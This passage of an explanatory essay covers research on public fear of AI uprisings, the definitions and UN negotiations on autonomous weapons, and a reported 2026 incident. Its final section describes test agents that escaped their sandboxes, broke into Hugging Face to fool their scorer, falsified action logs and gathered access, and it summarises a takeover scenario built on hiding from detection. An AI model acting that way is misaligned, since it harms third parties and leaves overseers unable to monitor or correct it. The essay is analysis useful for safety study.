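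Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's recollection that the press wrote only about Terminators, though the count covers just one serious newspaper. The share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s.

The evidence for that increase is limited. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, or about eight a year, so a few articles could noticeably change the figure for any one year. A paragraph counted if even one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. But they found a similar increase in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, using a program trained on the newspaper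 paragraphs.

The category is also too broad to separate the two fears. Fast and Horvitz gave Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as their examples of losing control, so paragraphs about vengeful robots and paragraphs about badly chosen goals would fall into the same category. A 2009 article they quote describes computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, debating limits on research. The article was evidently about the sceptical panel that Horvitz had chaired, yet it counts as evidence of growing fear.

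The newspaper's articles on AI were most strongly associated with the keyword "science fiction" in the early 1990s, long before worries about control increased. This is weak evidence against blaming films, because the two should have risen at about the same time if fiction had been the main cause. But people remember films for decades, and an editor's choice of keyword is a poor guide to what readers are thinking.

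### Asking the public directly

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 adults online, weighting the results to represent the UK population. They presented eight short descriptions of what AI might do, four hopeful and four fearful. The one they labelled "Uprising" read: "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." Of the respondents, 44% had come across the idea, 45% felt concerned about it and 7% felt excited. Thirty per cent thought it likely and 16% unlikely.

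Despite the label, these figures don't measure how many people fear a robot revolt. The sentence has nothing in it about consciousness or resentment, so someone who had read Russell carefully could be as concerned as someone who had only seen *The Terminator*. More people, 51%, were concerned that we would rely too much on machines and that machines would replace us at work and in relationships.

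When the researchers asked people to describe AI in their own words, 25% of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues think this is partly because films often give AI a body. Only 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*. But the question was about what AI is rather than where people had got their ideas, so fiction could have influenced many more than 2% of them. Someone who answers "scary robots" may well have a film in mind without saying so.

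Tabloids often put pictures of the Terminator beside even harmless AI stories. If the pictures had spread the idea of an uprising, one might expect poorer and less educated people to know it best. But only 39% of that group had come across the idea, compared with 47% of better-off and better-educated people. The result surprised the researchers, who had presumably expected the opposite. It doesn't show that the pictures had no effect, because the survey didn't ask people which newspapers they read.

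Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported on a British Science Association survey in which 36% of respondents agreed that AI threatens the long-term survival of humanity, and 60% expected it to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. The answers don't show what sort of threat people imagined.

Experts are more willing to blame fiction. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, most interviewees thought the dominant stories about AI came from science-fiction authors and not from the state of the technology. They may be right, but this was their opinion about what influences other people. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would show two groups the same article, with a picture of the Terminator for one and a data centre for the other, and then compare their fears.

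Diffusion's *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a representative survey, found that by 2026 the British public overwhelmingly favoured more active regulation of AI. (The summary gives the sample as 2,774 adults, and the full report, *UK AI Compass*, gives 2,911.) The full report also criticizes polls that ask only whether people are excited or afraid, and describes at least six distinct ways of thinking about AI. A former teacher told the researchers that AI was "for those people up there, it's not for us". Similarly, 62% of the people Cave and colleagues had asked years earlier said they could not influence how AI develops. People may want regulation because they distrust the companies or expect to lose their jobs, so their support for it is weak evidence that they fear a takeover.

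### Does talk of extinction distract people?

ITIF thought the warnings distracted people from AI's benefits, while Zador and LeCun thought they distracted people from its ordinary risks, such as unemployment and new kinds of warfare. The second complaint became common after 2022. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

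Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Afterwards everyone rated various risks.

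Reading about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their worry about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group, people considered those harms more likely than a catastrophe.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. The result of the second experiment was probably a fluke, although Hoes and Gilardi rightly call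 their findings on this point mixed.

The experiments have two limits that matter more. Participants read five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers had seen years of them. Participants could also give every risk a high score, but parliaments have limited time and research agencies have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the similar point that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

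The experiments also tested headlines about extinction rather than stories about conscious robots. Even if such a headline describes a machine with a badly chosen goal, a reader might still picture Skynet. To find out whether such images have distracted governments, researchers would have to compare what officials discussed and funded before and after the warnings, and separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT.

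## Autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026: the Pentagon and the United Nations

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a policy on such weapons, the same week that the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a ban on them. Countries have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to spend another two years developing international rules. Officials and campaigners have both mentioned the *Terminator* films, but much of the argument has been about what "autonomous" means.

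### Autonomy as a delegated function

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, tried to make the word "autonomy" less mysterious. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* described autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. By this definition, a drone that flies back to base when it loses its radio link has some autonomy, even if a person controls everything else it does.

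The Board complained that the word "autonomy" often made journalists and some military leaders think of "computers making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action". It said that people supervise every autonomous system at some level, and that the software contains the limits its designers set. It also wanted the Pentagon to stop ranking machines by "levels of autonomy", because one system can be at several levels at once. For example, a computer might steer an aircraft while a person chooses the targets.

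This account is much closer to Samuel than to Wiener, since everything the machine does comes from a decision to delegate. It is a good answer to the fear of a robot revolt, but supervision "at some level" can mean very little. If a munition spots a target 2 kilometres away and dives at 100 metres per second, its supervisor has 20 seconds to notice, understand and stop it. If she is watching ten munitions and they all dive at once, she has an average of two seconds for each.

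The Board warned that delegation could have unintended consequences and mentioned deaths from friendly fire, citing a study of the Patriot air-defence system. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after misidentifying them as missiles, killing three airmen. Crews were present and in charge of the batteries, which had no aims of their own.

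### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 21 November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons that a person is watching and could override. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular tank is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself.

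The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it leaves them to decide what is appropriate. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, although people often assume it does. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before the armed forces field them. Systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if a person supervises them, because there may be no time to approve each shot.

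The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the chance of "unintended engagements". The causes it lists, which include human error, software faults and enemy interference, are close to Wiener's worries.

The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the basic test. The new definition replaces "human operator" with "operator", which the glossary defines as a person. The revision also added requirements based on the department's ethical principles for AI.

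### One munition under four definitions

A loitering munition is a cross between a drone and a missile. It circles over an area, looks for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, attacks radars. Before launch, its operators choose a search area and the kinds of radar signal it should look for. It can then fly for hours. When it detects a matching signal, it dives at the source without anyone approving that particular attack.

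Under Directive 3000.09 the Harpy is an autonomous weapon, because the munition itself finds and picks the target. Its operators choose a type of radar and an area, but they may not know whether any such radar is there. Someone could still argue that this choice selects a "specific target group" and makes the Harpy only semi-autonomous. On the Board's account, the Harpy simply has some autonomous functions. The Board was advising on design and had little need to sort weapons into types.

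British doctrine set a much harder test. A Ministry of Defence note of 2011 reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", and a publication of 2017 kept that requirement. The 2011 note added that such systems would "in effect, be self-aware". Systems that merely followed programmed rules were "automated". The Harpy can't pass this test, which would require it to understand why its commander wanted a radar destroyed, and perhaps to leave the radar alone if destroying it no longer served his purpose.

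In a paper for the UN talks in April 2018, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. The weapon must be lethal, operate with no human intervention or control throughout its task, and be impossible to stop once started. It must also kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. The Harpy is lethal, but it lacks at least two of the five characteristics because it attacks only certain signals and does not learn.

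| Source of the definition | What makes a system autonomous | Does the Harpy qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, 2012 | A computer carries out a delegated function within set limits | Some of its functions do |
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023 | It selects and engages targets without further intervention | Yes |
| British doctrine, 2011 and 2017 | It understands higher-level intent | No, it is "automated" |
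| China, 2018 | It meets five conditions, including being unstoppable and indiscriminate | No |

A ban on "autonomous weapons" would therefore cover the Harpy under the American definition but not under the British or Chinese one. Britain could truthfully say it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. China could support a ban on their use, as it did in 2018, while keeping the Harpys it had bought from Israel in the 1990s.

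The Chinese definition leaves hardly anything to ban. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already forbids attacks that don't distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a weapon that killed regardless of who its targets were would be illegal without a new treaty. Besides, no sensible army would want a weapon it couldn't stop.

A broad definition of autonomous weapons would let negotiators regulate the less sophisticated ones, which a demanding definition would exclude. A respectable argument for the demanding definition is that the broad one also covers defensive systems that navies have relied on for decades and will not give up, so a ban based on it would probably attract few military powers. But negotiators can deal with that problem by banning only some of the weapons the broad definition covers.

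In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, which called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee thought this limited Britain's part in the international debate and made an agreed definition harder to reach. It wanted experts to produce a new definition within eight months, but the Ministry of Defence replied that it had no plans to change the existing one. In December 2023 a second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, found that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon and urged it to adopt one.

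It is unclear whether the image of a conscious machine produced these definitions. The British note of 2011 evidently alluded to the film when it raised the possibility of an involuntary journey towards a "Terminator-like reality", but that doesn't show that the film shaped its definition. A government also has an interest in wording that excludes its own weapons. Whatever the motive, a definition that requires understanding or self-awareness shifts the discussion from existing machines to hypothetical ones. This shift is the best evidence for the claim that the fear drew attention away from weapons already in use.

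### Selva's conundrum and Work's Iron Man

In 2016 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the term "Terminator conundrum" for what happens when a machine that can inflict mortal harm also has artificial intelligence. He wondered how people would know what was in such a vehicle's mind, if anyone could build a vehicle with one. The following year he told senators that he didn't think it was reasonable to put robots in charge of deciding whether to take a human life.

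Selva used the film to raise a serious question, but he combined the problem of machines that have minds with the problem of machines that attack targets nobody has approved. The Harpy can do the latter without a mind, so officials who wait for a machine with a mind before they face the conundrum will miss much of it.

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, used the same image to reassure people. In May 2016 he said that when he described his plans for combining people and machines, listeners "immediately start to think of Skynet and Terminator". He thought more of Iron Man, the comic-book hero whose armour makes him stronger but leaves him in control.

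The suit is a fair comparison for some military technology, such as software that helps a pilot sort through data. It fits missile defence less well, because there the machine is meant to react faster than a person can. Work himself had said that the United States might delegate authority to machines in areas like cyber and electronic warfare, where events happen too fast for people to react. He also worried that a rival might be more willing to delegate than the Americans were. This is Vinge's argument about competition, applied to weapons instead of superintelligence.

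In June 2016 the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* concluded that the Pentagon must speed up its use of autonomy, partly because adversaries would exploit it too. The Board thought that success depended on trust. A system had to be trustworthy by design, and people had to be able to tell whether it was still working within its competence. Trust mattered for commanders and operators, but also for lawmakers "and the American public". The Board was in effect warning that resistance outside the armed forces could hold autonomy back.

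The Board mostly recommended engineering and testing, which suggests that it did not blame Hollywood for all the distrust. A soldier may reasonably doubt that a drone will recognize an obstacle, and the way to address that doubt is to find out how often the drone fails.

This is also the main difficulty with the claim that fear of a robot revolt slowed useful autonomy. In 2012 the Board said that the images were limiting adoption only "in some cases". The two letters that introduce the report put more weight on other obstacles:

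- poor design
- poor coordination between the armed services
- the rush to send equipment to war without enough training or support
- operators' doubts that a system would work as intended.

The Board's examples of neglected technology were automatic take-off and landing, navigation between set points, path planning and automatic return to base. None of these involves a choice about whom to kill. If *The Terminator* made officers afraid to use such technology, the film did some harm, but bad equipment and hurried deployment explain most of the delay. The delay did not last. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years.

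### The campaign's case

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* on 19 November 2012, two days before the Pentagon's directive. They called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which no one had yet built. In April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

*Losing Humanity* argued first that machines could not comply with the laws of war. These require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. A commander who knew a radar stood beside a full school might decide against bombing the radar. The Harpy responds to the radar's signal and cannot detect the school. Its operators can only choose a search area they believe to be clear of civilians,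 and conditions there may change while the weapon is in the air.

This is a strong objection to using such weapons where civilians live. It is weaker at sea or in a desert, and better sensors might partly answer it. The second argument does not depend on sensors. Human Rights Watch pointed out that compassion sometimes stops soldiers from killing, and that a machine has none. This danger differs from that of a robot revolt, in which machines are dangerous because they have feelings.

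The roboticist Ronald Arkin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that a machine that feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge might commit fewer atrocities than a soldier does. In people, these emotions can lead to atrocities and compassion can prevent them, and nobody can say in general which effect is larger. But Arkin's argument leaves out that a dictator who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that compassion will make them refuse, and he would have no such worry about machines.

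The third argument was about responsibility. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, the programmer may not have foreseen it, the commander may not have intended it, and a court can't punish the machine. But a court could still convict a commander of recklessness for launching a weapon he had good reason to think was unpredictable. This gap in responsibility is narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest, though it widens as a weapon becomes harder to predict.

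AI and robotics researchers made a different case in an open letter in July 2015. They wrote that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, and gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for people who meet certain criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people choose their targets. They mainly feared that autonomous weapons would be cheap and easy to make and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", which terrorists could buy and dictators could use against their own people.

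The researchers who signed also feared a public backlash against AI as a whole. The Defense Science Board had much the same worry about public opinion, but it wanted to respond by making weapons more trustworthy, while the researchers wanted the weapons not to be built.

Toby Walsh, who helped to organise the letter, has said that he worries about machines much simpler than the Terminator that cannot reliably make the decisions people hand over to them. This is consistent with his doubts about the singularity, since a quadcopter can be dangerous without improving itself. *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the campaign's supporters showed at the UN in 2017, likewise featured swarms of tiny drones with explosive charges rather than conscious machines.

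Still, the campaign chose to put "killer robots" in its name. The phrase is easier to remember than "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and it brings to mind the machine that Walsh tells people not to worry about. The title *Losing Humanity* also referred to weapons that its publishers agreed did not yet exist. By concentrating on future, fully autonomous weapons, the campaign probably made it easier for governments to treat the Harpy and its successors as a separate issue.

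### What changes people's minds

Public opinion has unusual legal importance in this debate because of the Martens Clause, which dates from an 1899 treaty. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause leaves people under the protection of the principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would violate it. If most people find such weapons abhorrent, that is therefore a legal argument against them as well as a political one.

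Early polls seemed to help the campaign. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that 55% of Americans opposed the weapons. Michael Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, objected that pollsters were asking about the weapons without context. In two survey experiments, he gave different groups of Americans different information before asking their opinions. People were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when told that this would protect American troops.

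Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and his results make it risky to treat a single percentage as a measure of the public conscience. Opposition is still meaningful, because a person can sincerely want nobody to have a weapon and also want her own country to have it if the enemy does, as in the prisoner's dilemma behind Vinge's argument. An experiment also can't show that someone's first reaction is less considered than her reaction after reading about threatened troops.

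Neither result shows whether films have any influence. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No*, Kevin Young and Carpenter (2018) found that Americans who had seen more films with frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The association was stronger among the most politically active people, who are most likely to write to a politician or join a campaign.

This is better evidence than officials' recollections, but it is a correlation. People who are already uneasy about machines may choose films that confirm their unease, and people who watch a lot of science fiction may also have read more about real drones. And the study measured opposition to the weapons, which a viewer of *The Terminator* can have for reasons unrelated to its plot.

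The reasons people give for opposing autonomous weapons are mostly unrelated to a fear of machines turning against their makers. In a poll by Ipsos for the campaign, published in January 2019, 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed the weapons. About two-thirds of the opponents agreed that allowing machines to kill would cross a moral line, and more than half said that the weapons would be unaccountable. *Losing Humanity* makes the same arguments. However, respondents chose from a list of reasons, so the poll may have missed those who were thinking of Skynet.

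The films probably helped the campaign, mainly by getting it attention. A journalist who would ignore a dispute about sensors may write about killer robots. The films are much less likely to have changed any government's position. The countries that have resisted a treaty hardest are large arms producers, and their reasons are commercial and military.

### Agreeing on a text

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. If each state independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that none would object would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. In practice, the same few countries raise the objections.

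Informal meetings began in 2014, and an official group of governmental experts first met in 2017. In 2023 the member states asked this group to draw up the "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research arm. The Dutch chair produced a draft and revised it after each round of comments. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was already good enough to begin negotiations.

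The experts finished a year later, and nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was an advance on 2018, when Britain and China were using definitions that few existing weapons could meet. But EJIL: Talk!, an international law journal's blog, subtitled its article *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) "Consensus Without Agreement?" The question was reasonable, because countries can accept a description of a weapon and still disagree about whether to restrict it.

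The text affirms that people must exercise control and judgement for the use of such weapons to be lawful. The price of consensus was high, however. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what negotiators cut after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
- all international law except international humanitarian law
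- the mention of ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

If a treaty followed this text closely, a country might be free to develop and stockpile a weapon that it could not lawfully use. Without human rights law, the rules might not cover police who use such weapons in peacetime, which was one of the concerns of the 2015 open letter. The last cut matters most for systems that learn. An older munition like the Harpy follows fixed rules, so its operators can predict what kind of signal will set it off. It is harder to predict what a system trained on data will treat as a target.

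### The review conference of November 2026

Member states review the convention every five years, and campaigners hoped the November 2026 conference would order treaty negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within one year. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

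One Human Rights Watch official referred there to the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons, language also used in the singularity debate. Swarms of cheap drones could kill a great many people, but nothing in the campaign's case against them implies that they threaten human existence.

According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. They planned 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that a Peruvian ambassador then suggested 15 days in each of the next two years. This would add five days of negotiation and extend the talks by a year.

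The amount of support depends on what one counts. In September, 76 states wanted to move to negotiations, and 70 of them were members of the convention, a small majority of the convention's 128 members. On 29 October, 163 countries, about 84% of the UN's members, voted for a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly. A vote there shows which way most governments lean, but it can't compel anybody, and it is easier for a government than joining a treaty. In November, around 100 countries backed binding rules within a short time.

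The conference ran past its deadline into the early morning of 21 November. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that some formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that diplomats spent hours on a handful of words. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the countries settled on "develop".

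The group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to a binding treaty was "still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). It had been open since 2014. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which helps to uphold the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

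Opponents of a treaty are right that the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. But those laws assume that a person judges each attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A treaty could set limits on how large an area such a weapon may search, for how long, and for what kinds of target, which present law leaves each country to decide.

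Stop Killer Robots no longer asks for a ban on everything it calls autonomous. It wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC takes a similar position and would ban unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people. Under either proposal the Harpy would probably escape a ban, because it attacks radars and reacts to known signals, but its users would face limits. Both proposals deal with existing weapons more sensibly than the British and Chinese definitions did. However, the experts' text no longer mentions predictability, so the ICRC would have to get the idea restored.

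Enforcing such rules would also be hard. A software change could allow a drone to strike without a person's approval, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no difference. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, and described it as able to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish whether the weapon had chosen its own targets in that case. In later wars too, Anews notes, public information often doesn't reveal how far people were involved in a particular attack.

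Some observers and former military officials want countries to consider a process outside the convention, where no single state could block it. Campaigners did this with anti-personnel mines, which led to the 1997 treaty. The treaty greatly reduced the use and trade of mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. Five European members began to withdraw in 2025 because they feared Russia, which fits Horowitz's experimental finding that people accept a weapon more readily when an enemy has it.

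In November 2026, the ICRC gave a new reason for urgency. It said that worries about autonomous weapons had sharpened during the year, as AI systems showed that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them (ABC Color, *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas*, 2026). This fear applies strongly to a weapon run by a system that learns and plans, but hardly at all to one like the Harpy, which has chosen its own targets since about 1990, as its makers designed it to do.

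## The rogue agents of 2026: when the fear met real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Investigators found that most of the agents were looking for information about the program that would score their test, a much more limited aim than overthrowing people. In September, AI researchers resigned and warned of human extinction, and by the end of the month six technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

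### The breach of Hugging Face

An agent here is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, running commands on a computer. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems, to test what its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed virtual computer with no internet access.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions by using a shared internal service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. On 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's servers. They later gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems, and on 19 July a security alert led staff to begin shutting down the tests. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

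The difficulty of the test helps to explain what happened. Its 898 problems included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which probably had no solution. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. OpenAI now wants to train its models to stop, or to report that a task is broken.

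OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

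OpenAI's case was the largest of several. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and the organisations reportedly hadn't noticed, according to The Tribune's *AI debate over humanity’s future*. Google's Gemini was reportedly involved in a similar scare in September.

### What the agents were after

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the test's scorer, so that they could fool it. They had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had found each answer in the intended way. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, at first made the obvious guess that the agents wanted to steal the answers, as she explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026).

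OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The popular account of stolen answers is therefore only partly right. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour.

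None of this suggests malice. A Hugging Face employee who worked on his company's inquiry told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The case is closer to Wiener's bottle factory than to Skynet, because OpenAI wanted to measure its models' abilities, while the agents pursued a passing score.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined it, though OpenAI also quotes a few that refused. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed the email as manipulative, even though the agents had hacked the computer it would have been sent from.

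A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some agents also learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions. They were trying to deceive the scorer and seldom mentioned deceiving people, but the false entries could also mislead investigators, who read the same records.

The inquiry had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they could study, which ended on 13 July, and could remove confidential material. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

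### Singer's four conditions

Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won't Ever Happen* lists four conditions that P. W. Singer, who wrote *Wired for War* (2009) about military robots, thought a machine uprising would need. He said at the time that they did not exist. The table compares the conditions with the events of July 2026.

| Singer's condition | What happened in July 2026 | Met? |
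|---|---|---|
| Machines have a sense of self-preservation or ambition | Agents sought more access, but some sacrificed their own runs | Ambition in part, self-preservation no |
| They no longer depend on people | They ran on computers that companies owned and maintained | No |
| People have left out any failsafe | Staff could stop the agents, but the alarms were off | In part |
| They take people by surprise | OpenAI noticed eight days after the break-in began | Yes |

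Singer doubted the first condition because armies build robots "specifically to go off and get killed". Some of OpenAI's agents similarly volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test but give the others useful information. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one reasoned. Cotra recalled in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that another agent backed out of such an experiment to protect its result. Both agents were weighing scores rather than trying to stay alive.

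The agents' lack of a survival instinct is only partly reassuring, because the threat of a shutdown will not deter an agent that is willing to end its own run. Some agents also showed something like ambition. According to OpenAI, they stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might help the group. As Russell argued in 2019, a machine can have reason to seek power without any built-in desire for it.

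The agents still depended entirely on people. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same time, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. They included all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators, and the attack faded. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

Singer found it hard to believe that people who had grown up with *The Terminator* would forget to install an off switch. OpenAI had one, but for eight days nobody knew there was a reason to use it. This was the problem of time that Wiener described, and the longest delay was in noticing that something was wrong. The company had software that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but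 the company improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. So the company had been running the model without protections it already had. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

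Singer was too optimistic about whether machines could take people by surprise. He argued that semi-superintelligent robots would come before superintelligent ones, and said, "At each one of these stages, someone would push back." But an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. They fixed the immediate faults, and the tests resumed. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, 68 days before the alert that exposed the agents.

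In *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, Singer (2009) replaced surprise with the condition that the machines be more intelligent than people but lack good human qualities such as empathy. The July agents were not more intelligent than people in general. They also had some grasp of ethics, as the vetoed email shows, but it seldom restrained them.

### From a breach to a takeover

A serious accident requires much less than Singer's conditions for a takeover of the world. He also suspected that *The Terminator* was the wrong guide, and ended his article by asking why machines would plot a takeover "when we already can't do anything important without them".

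Cotra's account of a possible takeover relies on the same dependence. Agents would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They would then recruit newer, more capable models while the company handed them more and more of its work. Once governments and armies relied on these models, the agents might be able to seize power. The agents would never need to do without people, who would go on supplying the computers and electricity, so if Cotra is right, a takeover doesn't require Singer's second condition.

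She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage is hard to interpret, since nobody knows how far there is to go. More usefully, she predicted that agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation within six months. Each later step also requires people to miss something important, perhaps for months, which is easier to believe given that 68 days passed before OpenAI's alert.

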